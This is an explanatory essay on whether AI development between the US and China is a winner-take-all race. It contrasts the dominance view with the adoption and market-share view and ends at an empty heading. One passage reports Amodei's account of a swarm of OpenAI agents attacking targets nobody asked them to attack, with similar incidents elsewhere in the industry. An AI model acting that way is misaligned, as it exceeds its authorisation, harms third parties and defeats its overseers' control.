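# Is AI development a winner-take-all race? The space-race analogy and the consequences of race framing

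## What is meant by an AI race

An AI race is a contest, real or supposed, in which companies or countries try to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) faster than their rivals. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which build the most capable models in the world. Engineers call the most capable models at a given time frontier models. The Chinese companies a little behind them include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI.

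Race framing is the habit of describing AI development as a contest of speed against a rival. It often suggests that whoever finishes first will collect all or nearly all of the reward, which would make the contest winner-take-all. Whether AI development is winner-take-all matters because so much policy and money rests on the idea of a race with China. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) observes that people rarely ask what the finish line might look like.

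The best-known official statement of the idea is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In the introduction, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, three of President Trump's senior advisers, wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that it was imperative for the country and its allies to win it just "like we won the space race". Their reason was that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This doesn't quite fit the comparison, because the race to the Moon was won by arriving first, whereas the benefits they describe go to whoever has the largest ecosystem.

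The comparison met little resistance outside the government at the time. The Hill reported that observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it.

### How the race language spread

The language goes back to July 20, 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a development plan for AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders one of the plan's stated purposes in English as "to build China's first-mover advantage". A first-mover advantage is a benefit from being first that lasts after others have caught up technically. The State Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and set three goals: keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

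Most of the plan reads as industrial policy, though it also uses competitive language and some readers may know it only as the start of the race. In it, the State Council admitted that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan discusses at length the use of AI in factories, hospitals, pensions and city management, and it sets a target for the size of the core AI industry at each step, from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than a trillion in 2030.

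Six weeks later, Vladimir Putin supplied the slogan for the AI race when he told students, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was speaking at a "science lesson" that opened the Russian school year, according to Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. Quotations of the remark usually leave out his warning, reported in AP's *Putin* (2017), that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and his promise that Russia would share its know-how. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in the Texas National Security Review, credited him with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

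Americans began comparing AI development to the space race early. *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, an opinion piece in the Emirati newspaper Gulf News, paired Putin's remark with Lyndon Johnson's Cold War forecast that the winner in space would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is the fullest history of the race language, and is critical of it. It cites a sponsored article in The Atlantic in which the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on American innovation would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors.

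The supposed goal of the race has changed since then. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden came to fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain irreversible dominance, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for that reason. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. President Trump's officials still speak of a race, but several of them doubt that AGI is near, and they describe the goal as getting the world to use American technology.

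People were still using the language of a race daily in late 2026. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, asked how real the race was in the week when Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, were due to meet in Shenzhen and continue their talks on AI. By then the White House had begun calling the subject of those talks "superintelligence", a term for AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

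### Two claims in one word

The word "race" combines two claims about AI development, that the rivals are hurrying and that the first to arrive takes everything. Each claim needs its own evidence. Anyone can check whether the rivals are hurrying by looking at what companies spend, how quickly they release models and what governments tell them to do, but this evidence can't show whether the first to arrive will take everything.

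Whether competitors hurry is separate from how much depends on who comes first. Suppose two drivers, both late for a film, speed towards a car park with two hundred empty spaces. Both are hurrying, but the second to arrive only walks perhaps a minute further. If the car park instead has one space left, and both drivers have plenty of time and no idea that anyone else wants it, neither hurries, but the first to turn in gets the space and the second gets nothing.

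Whether countries and companies are hurrying to develop AI is a separate question from whether only one of them can win. American and Chinese companies might be working as fast as they can towards a reward that all of them will end up sharing. Or a government might be moving slowly towards a prize that only one country can have. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive blueprint for national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. That is some evidence that Beijing is not hurrying towards AGI, but it has no bearing on what would happen to a country that got there second.

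The claims reinforce each other, which is probably why people move from one to the other so easily. A government that believes in a single prize has a reason to hurry, and its rival may then take the hurry as proof that the prize exists. Rivals can also start hurrying when neither believes in a prize. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less secure. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of an AI race can produce such a dilemma.

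### Companies and countries

The meaning of "AI race" also depends on who is supposed to be racing. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute, James Lewis argued that AI competition is largely a business matter, in which dozens of private firms follow market forces and the most reliable measures of success are revenue and market share. He contrasted it with the arms races that gave us the phrase. When Britain and its European competitors built up their navies in the late 19th century, observers could tell who was ahead by counting battleships. Most of the people developing AI do answer to shareholders, though Lewis's description fits the companies better than it fits the armed forces that now want their products.

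The contests among firms and among countries can have different outcomes. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design underlying today's chatbots, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google, as Arbel and Tokson recount. Google lost its lead, but the United States kept its own because both companies are American.

A company's interests can also differ from those of its home country. Nvidia, the American chip designer, earns money when it sells to Chinese customers, but Americans disagree about whether those sales benefit the United States. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that American chips, even older ones, help Chinese developers improve their models. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, countered that the sales slow Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei by depriving it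 of revenue. Both men wanted America to win, but they apparently had different measures of winning.

### What counts as winning

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the security scholars Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races between the United States and China. The two countries are competing to invent the most advanced AI, bring it into their armed forces and intelligence agencies, spread it through their economies, and supply the rest of the world with the underlying technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which both cut corners on safety, and Kahl and Mitre want both countries to avoid it. Four meanings of victory recur in what officials and executives say.

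The race to build the first AGI is the meaning of "AI race" closest to an ordinary race. Much of the reason for wanting to be first is the decisive strategic advantage, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, quotes the writer Dan Wang on how a lab or state might gain one. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command systems through cyberattacks, or it might improve itself, over weeks or even hours, until nobody else could catch up. The second route is called recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This race would at least have something like a finish line, although people who disagree about the definition of AGI may also disagree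 about when somebody has crossed it.

Military superiority is a separate goal, since an army can fail to use what its country's laboratories have invented. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, declared that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", in words that Arbel and Tokson quote. Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that victory goes to the country that brings new technology into war-fighting most rapidly and effectively. (Scale was selling AI services to the Pentagon, Transformer notes, and won a contract worth $249 million in 2022.)

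The Trump administration's AI advisers have preferred to measure the race by market share. "The metric is market share," Krishnan told Axios. David Sacks, while he was the White House's "AI czar", defined winning as 80%, but applied that figure to three different quantities. In the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, winning means that American companies hold 80% of the AI market in five years. In remarks that MeriTalk reported, it means that American technology makes up 80% of the world's computing power. Kahl and Mitre quote a version in which 80% of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning the chips, models and applications. This last quantity is hard to measure. Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small units of text that models process, but nobody has a good count of them for Chinese systems.

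The remaining meaning of an AI race is a competition for the widest use of AI, both at home and through sales abroad. Economists call a technology's spread to other firms, countries and users diffusion. They expect it to matter most for general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, according to Transformer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress", including efficiency and adoption.

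Who is winning can depend on which of these meanings is used. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run. An American factory that runs one of these Chinese models adds to both American use of AI and the Chinese share of the world's AI, but the company that made the model may earn nothing.

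On its page for the Action Plan, the White House calls for the most powerful AI systems, the leading applications, and worldwide adoption of American AI. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Colin Kahl objected that the government was treating these aims as one contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". He thought it more likely that each country would lead in some parts of AI and trail in others.

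People define winning differently, but they mostly measure the race by the lead, which is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimated the lead at about six and a half months in late 2026, based on dozens of tests of the best Chinese and American models. A lead can shrink even if the leader doesn't slow down. For instance, followers can study open-weight models or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

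Sacks said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and concluded that "every month counts". That follows if a few months decide who gets the reward, but we cannot tell whether they do from the size of the lead. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when the researcher Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

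There are three competing views of the AI race. The first is that whoever builds advanced AI first gains lasting dominance. The second is that the contest is real but is for adoption and market share, which are won gradually. The third is that racing defeats its own purpose, or that the race is largely a story that companies and officials tell. These views differ on whether there is a finish line, when a technology contest rewards only the first to succeed, and how long a lead in AI lasts.

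## The view that the first to build advanced AI gains lasting dominance

Many people who want their country to hurry believe that AI development is a winner-take-all contest. They expect very powerful AI to arrive soon and to speed up its own improvement, so that a small lead grows into a large one. They think a large lead will bring military and economic dominance. They also think it is worth hurrying to be first because a rival's dominance would be far worse than their own country's.

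*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine" and quotes the best-known people who hold it. If any step toward dominance fails, coming first may still be very valuable, but competitors can catch up later.

### The argument in its holders' terms

The central idea of this view is the decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as one large enough for its holder to "achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than having the largest economy or the best army. Gaining such an advantage would also end the race. By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) remark in *Against racing to AGI* that there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest.

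People who hold this view think AI powerful enough to give lasting dominance is close. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it might be only one or two years away but could also be considerably further off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that did much to spread the case for racing.

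The number of good researchers and how fast they work now limit how fast AI improves. If AI could do their jobs, that limit would disappear, and each new model would be a better researcher than the last. A shortage of chips or energy might still slow progress, but perhaps AI could ease that by designing faster chips. Aschenbrenner concluded that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, since a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones.

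An Anthropic pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. So far this looks wrong, or at least premature, since Chinese developers are still only months behind.

Better AI could give a country power over others through its economy. If AI took over most labour, output and technology would surge, and the leading country could buy or invent a superior army. AI could also give it power more directly. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking and billions of drones. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises Amodei's list, which includes swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and a strategic adviser he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

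In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI, then shares the benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. At best, he hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to offer China a deal, but only once it was clear that America would win.

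In September 2026, Amodei called for AI development to slow down but still held that democracies must stay ahead. A Chinese lead, he wrote, "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world." Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage at length in *The Race to What?*. Amodei argued that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run risks of losing control of AI that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In January, he had called China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

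The fear of Chinese military dominance doesn't depend on American companies being more careful, and Amodei reports safety incidents at those companies in the same September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and says similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

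China can make the same argument about the United States. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a top Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere, and China's Commerce Ministry said the United States wanted to monopolize the industry. If each side thinks the other's dominance would be a disaster, both have a reason to develop AI faster.

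Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the reason to race as a game. If neither country races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. The numbers only rank the outcomes by preference, and the ranking depends on the belief that the winner gains dominance. Without that belief, losing is much less frightening, since the loser may catch up in time.

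### How a six-month lead might grow

In a hypothetical race, the leader reaches the starting point, at which AI does most AI research, six months before the follower, and both improve along the same path from there. Six months is close to the present American lead. AI's capability at the starting point is set to 1.

If capability doubles every four months, the leader's capability doubles one and a half times during its six-month head start, making it about 2.8 times (2^1.5) as capable as the follower when the follower starts. Both then grow at the same rate, so the leader permanently remains 2.8 times as capable.

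If each doubling makes the next one faster, successive doublings might take four months, two months, one month and half a month. After 7.5 months, the leader would have doubled four times and stand at 16. The follower would be a month and a half into its first doubling and stand at about 1.3.

| Months after the leader starts | Follower | Leader, steady doublings | Leader, shortening doublings | Leader's multiple of the follower, steady | Leader's multiple of the follower, shortening |
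|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 8 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| 7.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 16 | 2.8 | 12.3 |

The view that a small lead becomes decisive depends on something like the shortening pattern, in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. But even that pattern doesn't make the lead last. The follower is still only six months behind and will reach 16 at month 13.5. The doublings also can't keep shortening at this rate, because capability would become infinite after eight months. If the leader's progress levels off at 16, the follower catches up six months later.

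For its dominance to last, the leader has to either do something irreversible while the gap is wide, such as stopping the follower's programme, or have an advantage that reinforces itself in a way the follower can't repeat.

In an intermediate pattern, AI might speed up research only once, cutting the doubling time from four months to two. After both sides had made the change, a six-month lead would be worth three doublings. The leader would be eight times ahead instead of 2.8 times, but that ratio would not keep growing.

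### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Amodei thinks the first to build advanced AI will gain lasting dominance. He writes that since roughly the summer of 2026, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He says recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, and that Anthropic and others have described it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says AI has gone in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

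These reports come from the head of Anthropic and describe his own industry. He can see things that outsiders can't, and he was arguing for a slowdown that would constrain his own firm. But Anthropic sells the models in question, so an independent check would be useful.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how fast research goes. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project finishes in half the time, and there is no more coding time to save. The remaining time may go to waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones to try. Faster progress since the summer would fit either a one-off speed-up or the start of a pattern in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Telling them apart would require seeing several successive doublings on the same measure.

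Forecasts of the effects of full automation are more dramatic. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that automating AI research might make software progress three to six times as fast. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) translates this as a cut in the doubling time from about six months to one or two. The estimate assumes that automation has already happened, so it is not evidence that automation has arrived or that the acceleration would continue.

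Mateusz, a researcher who examined the case for racing for the group Convergence Analysis, raised a more basic objection in early 2025. He argued that nobody knows what conditions recursive self-improvement needs or where its limits are, so a government that bets on it doesn't understand what it is betting on. The objection loses some force if Amodei is right that the process has begun, though Amodei hasn't shown where it stops.

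### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A lasting advantage could come from economic growth rather than war. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when the countries that industrialised pulled ahead of the rest after centuries in which most economies had grown at similarly slow rates.

Tom Davidson takes the comparison much further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he says his conclusions are tentative. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks that AGI and robots together could change this, because a country could turn output directly into more workers, who produce more output, and so on. The growth rate would then rise with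 the size of the economy. He writes this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly the economy's size affects its growth rate.

If k is 0.05 in the formula and two economies start at sizes 2 and 1, the larger is three times as big as the smaller after five years and 11 times as big after nine.

The largest national economy could still be outgrown by other countries trading with one another. The United States, for example, produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the others together would form an economy three times its size. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson finds it plausible that one could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United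 States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy what the leader had to discover. Even the graph OpenAI published when it announced its o1 model made similar systems easier to reproduce, and anyone can buy a robot and take it apart to study it. American companies would also want to sell their technology abroad. If AI could tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, several American firms would compete to provide it, and Germany would have the robots. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading.

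A commenter on an online copy of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that copying would become much harder once AI did the research. No human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and it would be easier to keep AI systems from leaking than a whole industry of people. The commenter thought that even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone, as long as the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade. That may be right about research secrets, but it doesn't address the robots in Germany.

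Copying now helps Chinese developers keep up with American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice the present gap, if they couldn't follow the American developers so closely.

Davidson also considers how a leader might make its position permanent by seizing most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead. Otherwise, its rivals would catch up once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, much as the follower does in the six-month example. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a leader that controlled the rest would stay ahead without better technology. Davidson isn't sure, though, that a country with 60% of the world economy could take more than 60% of those resources.

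Sytsma studied the same question with a simulation that gives one bloc a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months over another and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. The most important parameter is the rate at which the quality gap grows or shrinks in response to its own size. A negative rate means that copying shrinks the gap, while a positive rate means that a larger gap grows faster, as it would with recursive self-improvement.

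A lead could also grow without self-improvement, because wide use of AI might produce data that improves the models, and better models might bring wider use. In the simplest version of the simulation, this loop widens the lead if βρ > λₓλ_z, where β is how much use improves quality, ρ is how much quality increases use, and the two λs are the rates at which gaps in quality and use would otherwise close.

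Only about a fifth of the runs ended with the two blocs returning to parity. The leader's income reached more than 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 53% of runs with a six-month head start and capital that moves quickly. That share was 46% with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one. Self-reinforcing quality gaps appeared in 96% of these extreme outcomes.

These percentages are easy to misread as the chance of dominance. Sytsma drew the crucial number evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice of range made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. He says history offers no precedent for the positive values. "Divergence" also includes some modest outcomes. In the runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The simulation is therefore better evidence about what dominance would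 require than about whether it will happen.

### From better AI to military dominance

A country with nuclear weapons can deter a much stronger one. To dominate it, the leader in AI would have to destroy or block nearly all of that country's weapons, and be confident of this beforehand. If the weaker country launched 500 warheads, a defence that stopped 99% of them would still let five through, and few governments would accept losing five cities to gain supremacy.

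Aschenbrenner answered this objection by writing that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. Better sensors and targeting could improve missile defence, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Others who hold the view suggest that cyberattacks could disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. All of this is possible, but these are predictions about weapons that nobody has built, while nuclear missiles already exist. The follower could also use its own AI, six months behind, to help it hide its weapons better or build more of them.

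An economic route like Davidson's seems to avoid the problem, since the leader needn't attack anyone, but he deliberately leaves out whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. A nuclear power that saw itself becoming permanently irrelevant might well threaten force.

The leader also needs time to turn better AI into physical capacity. By Sytsma's figures, a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre takes 15 months to five and a half years. A follower whose AI is six months behind will match the leader's present models before the leader's first new chip factory opens. Bauschard gives the example of drones, where somebody still has to find the minerals, make the parts, power the factories and move the finished aircraft to the fighting, however well an AI scores on tests.

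Proponents of this view reply that AI would also speed up the building. The size of this speedup is very uncertain. Davidson considers a single company that tries to outgrow the rest of the world. If it started with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion. But he estimates that machinery would take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion over the same nine months. He has since said that faster doubling looks more plausible if AI research has already advanced a long way.

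Even a country that became far stronger than its rivals might struggle to control them. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also cites the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt to make contact. The island is a weak example, as he partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain by conquering it.

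The wars are better evidence, but only about governing a country. Stopping a rival's AI programme might take much less, perhaps destroying some data centres and credibly threatening to destroy any replacements. The leader in AI would still have to be willing to make the threat, and the United States made no such threat to stop the Soviet bomb between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

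### What would it mean to lead?

Amodei warns about a Chinese lead without specifying what China would lead in. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities Amodei means, how large the lead would be and how long it would last. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins", which also doesn't specify what the winner would lead in.

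For Bauschard, a difference matters if it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American weapons systems through cyberspace and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage, regardless of which country had the highest-ranked chatbots. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes how a country could come out ahead with weaker models. China might accept AI that is a year or two behind and build it into robots, drones and missile targeting, while the United States used its better AI to answer questions from data centres.

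Someone who believes in the dominance argument can reasonably reply to this that the lead that matters is in automating AI research, because a country with that lead can soon pull ahead in drones and factories too. If that is right, a year's delay would be ruinous for China however many robots it had. But this reply depends on the claim in dispute. If AI's improvement doesn't keep accelerating, or if factories can't keep up with it, the country with more robots may be better placed.

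Even a runaway lead in AI research would benefit whoever held it only if they could control the AI they built. Amadori and colleagues identify beliefs about control as what separates those who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance from those who expect it to bring human extinction. Bauschard finds it odd that Amodei worries about AI escaping human control yet imagines China's AI as an obedient instrument of the state. The two fears are compatible, since Amodei treats military dominance as something China might achieve if it kept control of its AI.

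## The view that the race is for adoption and market share

Many people who speak of an AI race think the United States and China are competing to spread AI, and don't expect a single invention to settle the race. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate in May 2025 that a country "can win a lap but lose the race". On this view, a country could build the best model and still lose because too few people use it.

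This view has a commercial version and an economic one. In the commercial version, America wins if most of the world buys American chips and models. In the economic version, a country grows stronger over decades by using AI throughout its own economy. Smith argued for both in the same testimony, and people often treat them as one, but they can lead to different policies.

### The American technology stack

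David Sacks, quoted in Transformer, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) divides the AI stack into three layers: infrastructure such as data centres, chips and electricity at the bottom, models and the software for building with them in the middle, and applications such as ChatGPT at the top.

Smith thinks that success in each layer helps the others. Data centres let developers build models, models let other people build applications, and revenue from those applications pays for more data centres. Customers may also find it hard to leave. In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gives his own company as an example. He says Nvidia had 25 years to build the software and business relationships around its chips, and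 that for much of that time nobody noticed. A rival with an equally good chip would still have to persuade people to rewrite programs that already work.

Smith's historical example is telecommunications equipment. Western companies such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and defined the international standards. Then Huawei invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and Huawei's equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks. Smith saw early signs that China would try the same with AI by offering developing countries subsidised chips and local data centres. He concluded that "the fastest first mover" would probably win the export race.

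The example doesn't quite support the conclusion, because Huawei overtook companies that had invented the products and set the standards. Being first to sell to a particular country may still help, since a government that has just paid for one network is unlikely to want another for some years. But that is a much weaker claim than saying the first inventor takes the world market.

Sacks's target was an 80% market share for American companies, and he said that an 80% share for Huawei would mean the United States had done something "very, very wrong", as the Washington Examiner reported. He didn't say what it would mean if American companies held half the market and Chinese companies held most of the rest, although rivals often share a market.

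In December 2025, Huang gave a mixed assessment of the American position. He thought China had twice as much energy as the United States and could build data centres much faster. He thought the best American models were perhaps six months ahead, but that China was far ahead in open-source ones. He saw a large American lead only in chips, which Nvidia sells and which he thought were generations ahead of China's.

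### How wide use makes a country stronger

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding developed the economic version of this view in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power through its use across an economy, and that the country that uses it best need not be the one that invented it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debate the book with him in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

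Ding recognises a general-purpose technology by three features: it can keep improving for a long time, many industries can use it, and it works with other inventions. These features make it valuable but slow to spread, because each industry has to work out its own uses.

A country therefore needs many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. Ding calls the education and training that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". During the First Industrial Revolution it included mechanics' institutes, which held night lectures, and in the computer age it included university degrees in computer science. Both gave more people the knowledge to adapt a new technology to their own industry.

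Businesses then have to reorganise around the technology. Many early electric factories replaced a steam engine with a large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. *Engines of Power* (2021), which applies the theory to armed forces, notes that the main gains in productivity came only after factories gave each machine its own motor. Computers also took time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s.

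A country that invents a technology can fall behind a rival that adopts it faster. Suppose a technology raises output by 20% wherever businesses adopt it. The inventing country spreads it to another 2% of its economy each year. A rival starts five years later but has more trained engineers, so it adds 4% a year. After ten years the technology has reached a fifth of both economies. After 25 years it has reached half of the inventor's economy, raising total output by 10%, and 80% of the rival's, raising total output by 16%.

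Ding argues against the leading-sector theory, the main rival to his own, which holds that a country rises by dominating an important new industry. In the late 19th century, Germany had the leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists, so under that theory it should have gained the most, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, and of manufacturing with interchangeable parts. He argues that even in chemicals, the Americans gained more by applying basic processes across many industries than the Germans did from their breakthroughs.

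Ding also discusses Japan, whose companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. He argues that Japan never overtook the United States because computers spread more widely through the American economy. David Kang, one of the reviewers, suggests a simpler reason, that Japan had too few people and put off the economic reforms it needed.

Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, because in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%. These figures can't come from the same measure, because Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so 85% of American output per person would give it a little over 40% of American total output. By that measure, Kang's point about population looks stronger than Ding allows. Ding's reply also doesn't address the missing reforms.

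Daniel Drezner objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers have found ways to estimate this early, for instance by counting how many different kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also doubts that politicians will plan for benefits that are decades away. Ding admits the difficulty but thinks they could at least avoid harmful policies, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. In his book, Ding judged the United States better placed than China to train the people who would spread AI.

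### What adoption figures measure

If Ding is right, the measures to watch are how widely and how well people use AI. But an adoption rate depends heavily on what counts as adoption. Smith describes a six-week trial at the Texas transport department in which 97% of participants used an AI assistant at some point, while 68% made it part of their daily work. Either figure could be reported as the adoption rate. Participants also reported saving an average of 12 hours a week on routine tasks, though this was their own estimate and Microsoft, a partner in the trial, sells such assistants.

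In his 2024 book, Ding found that American businesses were ahead of Chinese ones in adopting technology. Huang worries that the United States could fall behind in applying AI, because he thinks about 80% of Chinese people would say AI will do more good than harm, while Americans would answer the other way round. He was guessing at the result of a poll, and the poll would measure people's expectations of AI, which can be negative even if they use it every day at work.

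Asking companies whether they use AI would come closer, but a company with a single chatbot subscription would count the same as one that had rebuilt its business around AI. The electric factories that kept their old shafts and belts would also have counted as adopters. Sriram Krishnan's idea of counting tokens would at least measure the volume of use, though a model that gives wordy answers would score higher than one that gives the same information concisely.

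### Countries that aren't trying to win

Most countries cannot realistically aim to invent the best AI or to sell it to 80% of the world. The economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) that the language of an arms race harms these "middle powers" because it suggests they must choose between America and China. She thinks they would do better to secure a place in the international networks that produce AI.

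About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, and AI depends on similar supply networks for its chips, data centres and power. A country can therefore gain by providing goods or services that others need, and by identifying where it relies too heavily on a few suppliers. Coyle recommends using government purchases to support domestic companies, enforcing competition law and backing open-source models.

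Vietnam has supported a large domestic company, FPT, while researching models for its own language and forming partnerships abroad. India has built public digital systems and now sells the "India stack" to other countries. Coyle is less impressed by Britain, which has strong research and expertise in fields such as finance but pays for computing power without connecting it to plans for using it.

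These examples show that countries can choose their own strategy, though it is too early to tell how well the strategies work. Coyle believes that few parts of the AI stack leave a country with no alternative. That may be true, but an alternative can be much worse or come from the other great power, so some governments may still have to take sides when they buy the most advanced chips or models.

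She also thinks people mistake a contest between companies for one between countries. Competition for market share is a nearly zero-sum game, because one company can gain share only if others lose it, but two countries can both use AI more widely and become richer.

### How easily can a country lose market share?

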